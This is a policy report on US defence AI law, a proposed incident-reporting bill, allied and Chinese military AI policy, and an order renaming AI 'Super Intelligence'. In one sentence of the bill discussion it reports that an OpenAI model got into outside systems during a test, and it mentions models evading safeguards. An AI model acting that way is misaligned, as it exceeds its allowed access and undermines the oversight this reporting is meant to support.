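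Harrigan's definition of AGI itself is harder to apply. It requires a system to match or exceed human experts across "a wide variety of domains", including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. If a system must meet that standard in every listed domain, one that beats experts at everything except persuasion isn't AGI. If the list only gives examples, it is unclear how many domains are enough. This ambiguity could matter less if the Pentagon acts on the lower tiers.

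A member can offer an amendment without the House adopting it or even voting on it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. A proposal has to survive negotiations between the two chambers to become law.

In October 2026, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a Senate bill that relies on reports from the companies. According to Vincent, it would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and seven days to report worrying behaviour after finding it material. They would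 also have to describe past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt.

These deadlines suit the pace of AI far better than those of Section 1533. If a supplier's model got into outside systems during a test, as an OpenAI model did in August, the Pentagon might hear about it within days. But the bill's coverage depends on the size of a contract, so it could miss a small company with a very dangerous model. It would also let the company make the first judgement about what is material. The bill had not become law by October, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

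### Britain, France and China

British and French defence policy has mostly dealt with the uses of AI and human control over it. Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2022 describes AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that may let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. Simple image-recognition software fits that description as well as a frontier model does. In 2021 France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. France created an AI agency within its defence ministry in 2024.

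China's 2019 defence white paper describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks, China called for human control of weapons and urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Neither document goes as far as Rong and Hu's essay on AGI.

Rules based on use and control avoid having to define AGI, and they apply to crude autonomous weapons that a cognitive threshold would miss. But they give planners less reason than Section 1535 does to prepare for a system that nobody has built yet.

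### The order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This has made US government documents harder to understand, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, and the new term makes it sound as if AI has passed AGI.

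The legal definition has not changed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order as defining Super Intelligence as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing law. That law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The definition therefore includes both PANDA, the Air Force software that predicts which aircraft parts need repair, and ordinary spam filters.

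The law firm Wiley says in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged. But it starts a process that could later change the definition. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose legal language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence. That period ended on 28 November, and no proposal seems to be public yet. Congress would still have to pass any proposal.

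For now, "Super Intelligence" usually means "AI" in federal documents. Agencies use the two terms inconsistently, so a search for official papers needs both. Giella found a State Department web page that describes a programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and existing programmes continue. The head of this office leads the Section 1533 team, and the law still uses the old title.

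Sections 1533 and 1535 also take their definition of AI from the 2019 defence act, while the order uses one from a different law. A change to the order's definition would therefore not automatically change what either section covers.

The order's terminology may be especially confusing in the steering committee's report, which Section 1535 requires to discuss AGI. The order applies to reports but doesn't replace that term. If the Pentagon follows both, it could tell Congress in January that Super Intelligence is approaching artificial general intelligence, even though "superintelligence" usually means something more capable than AGI.
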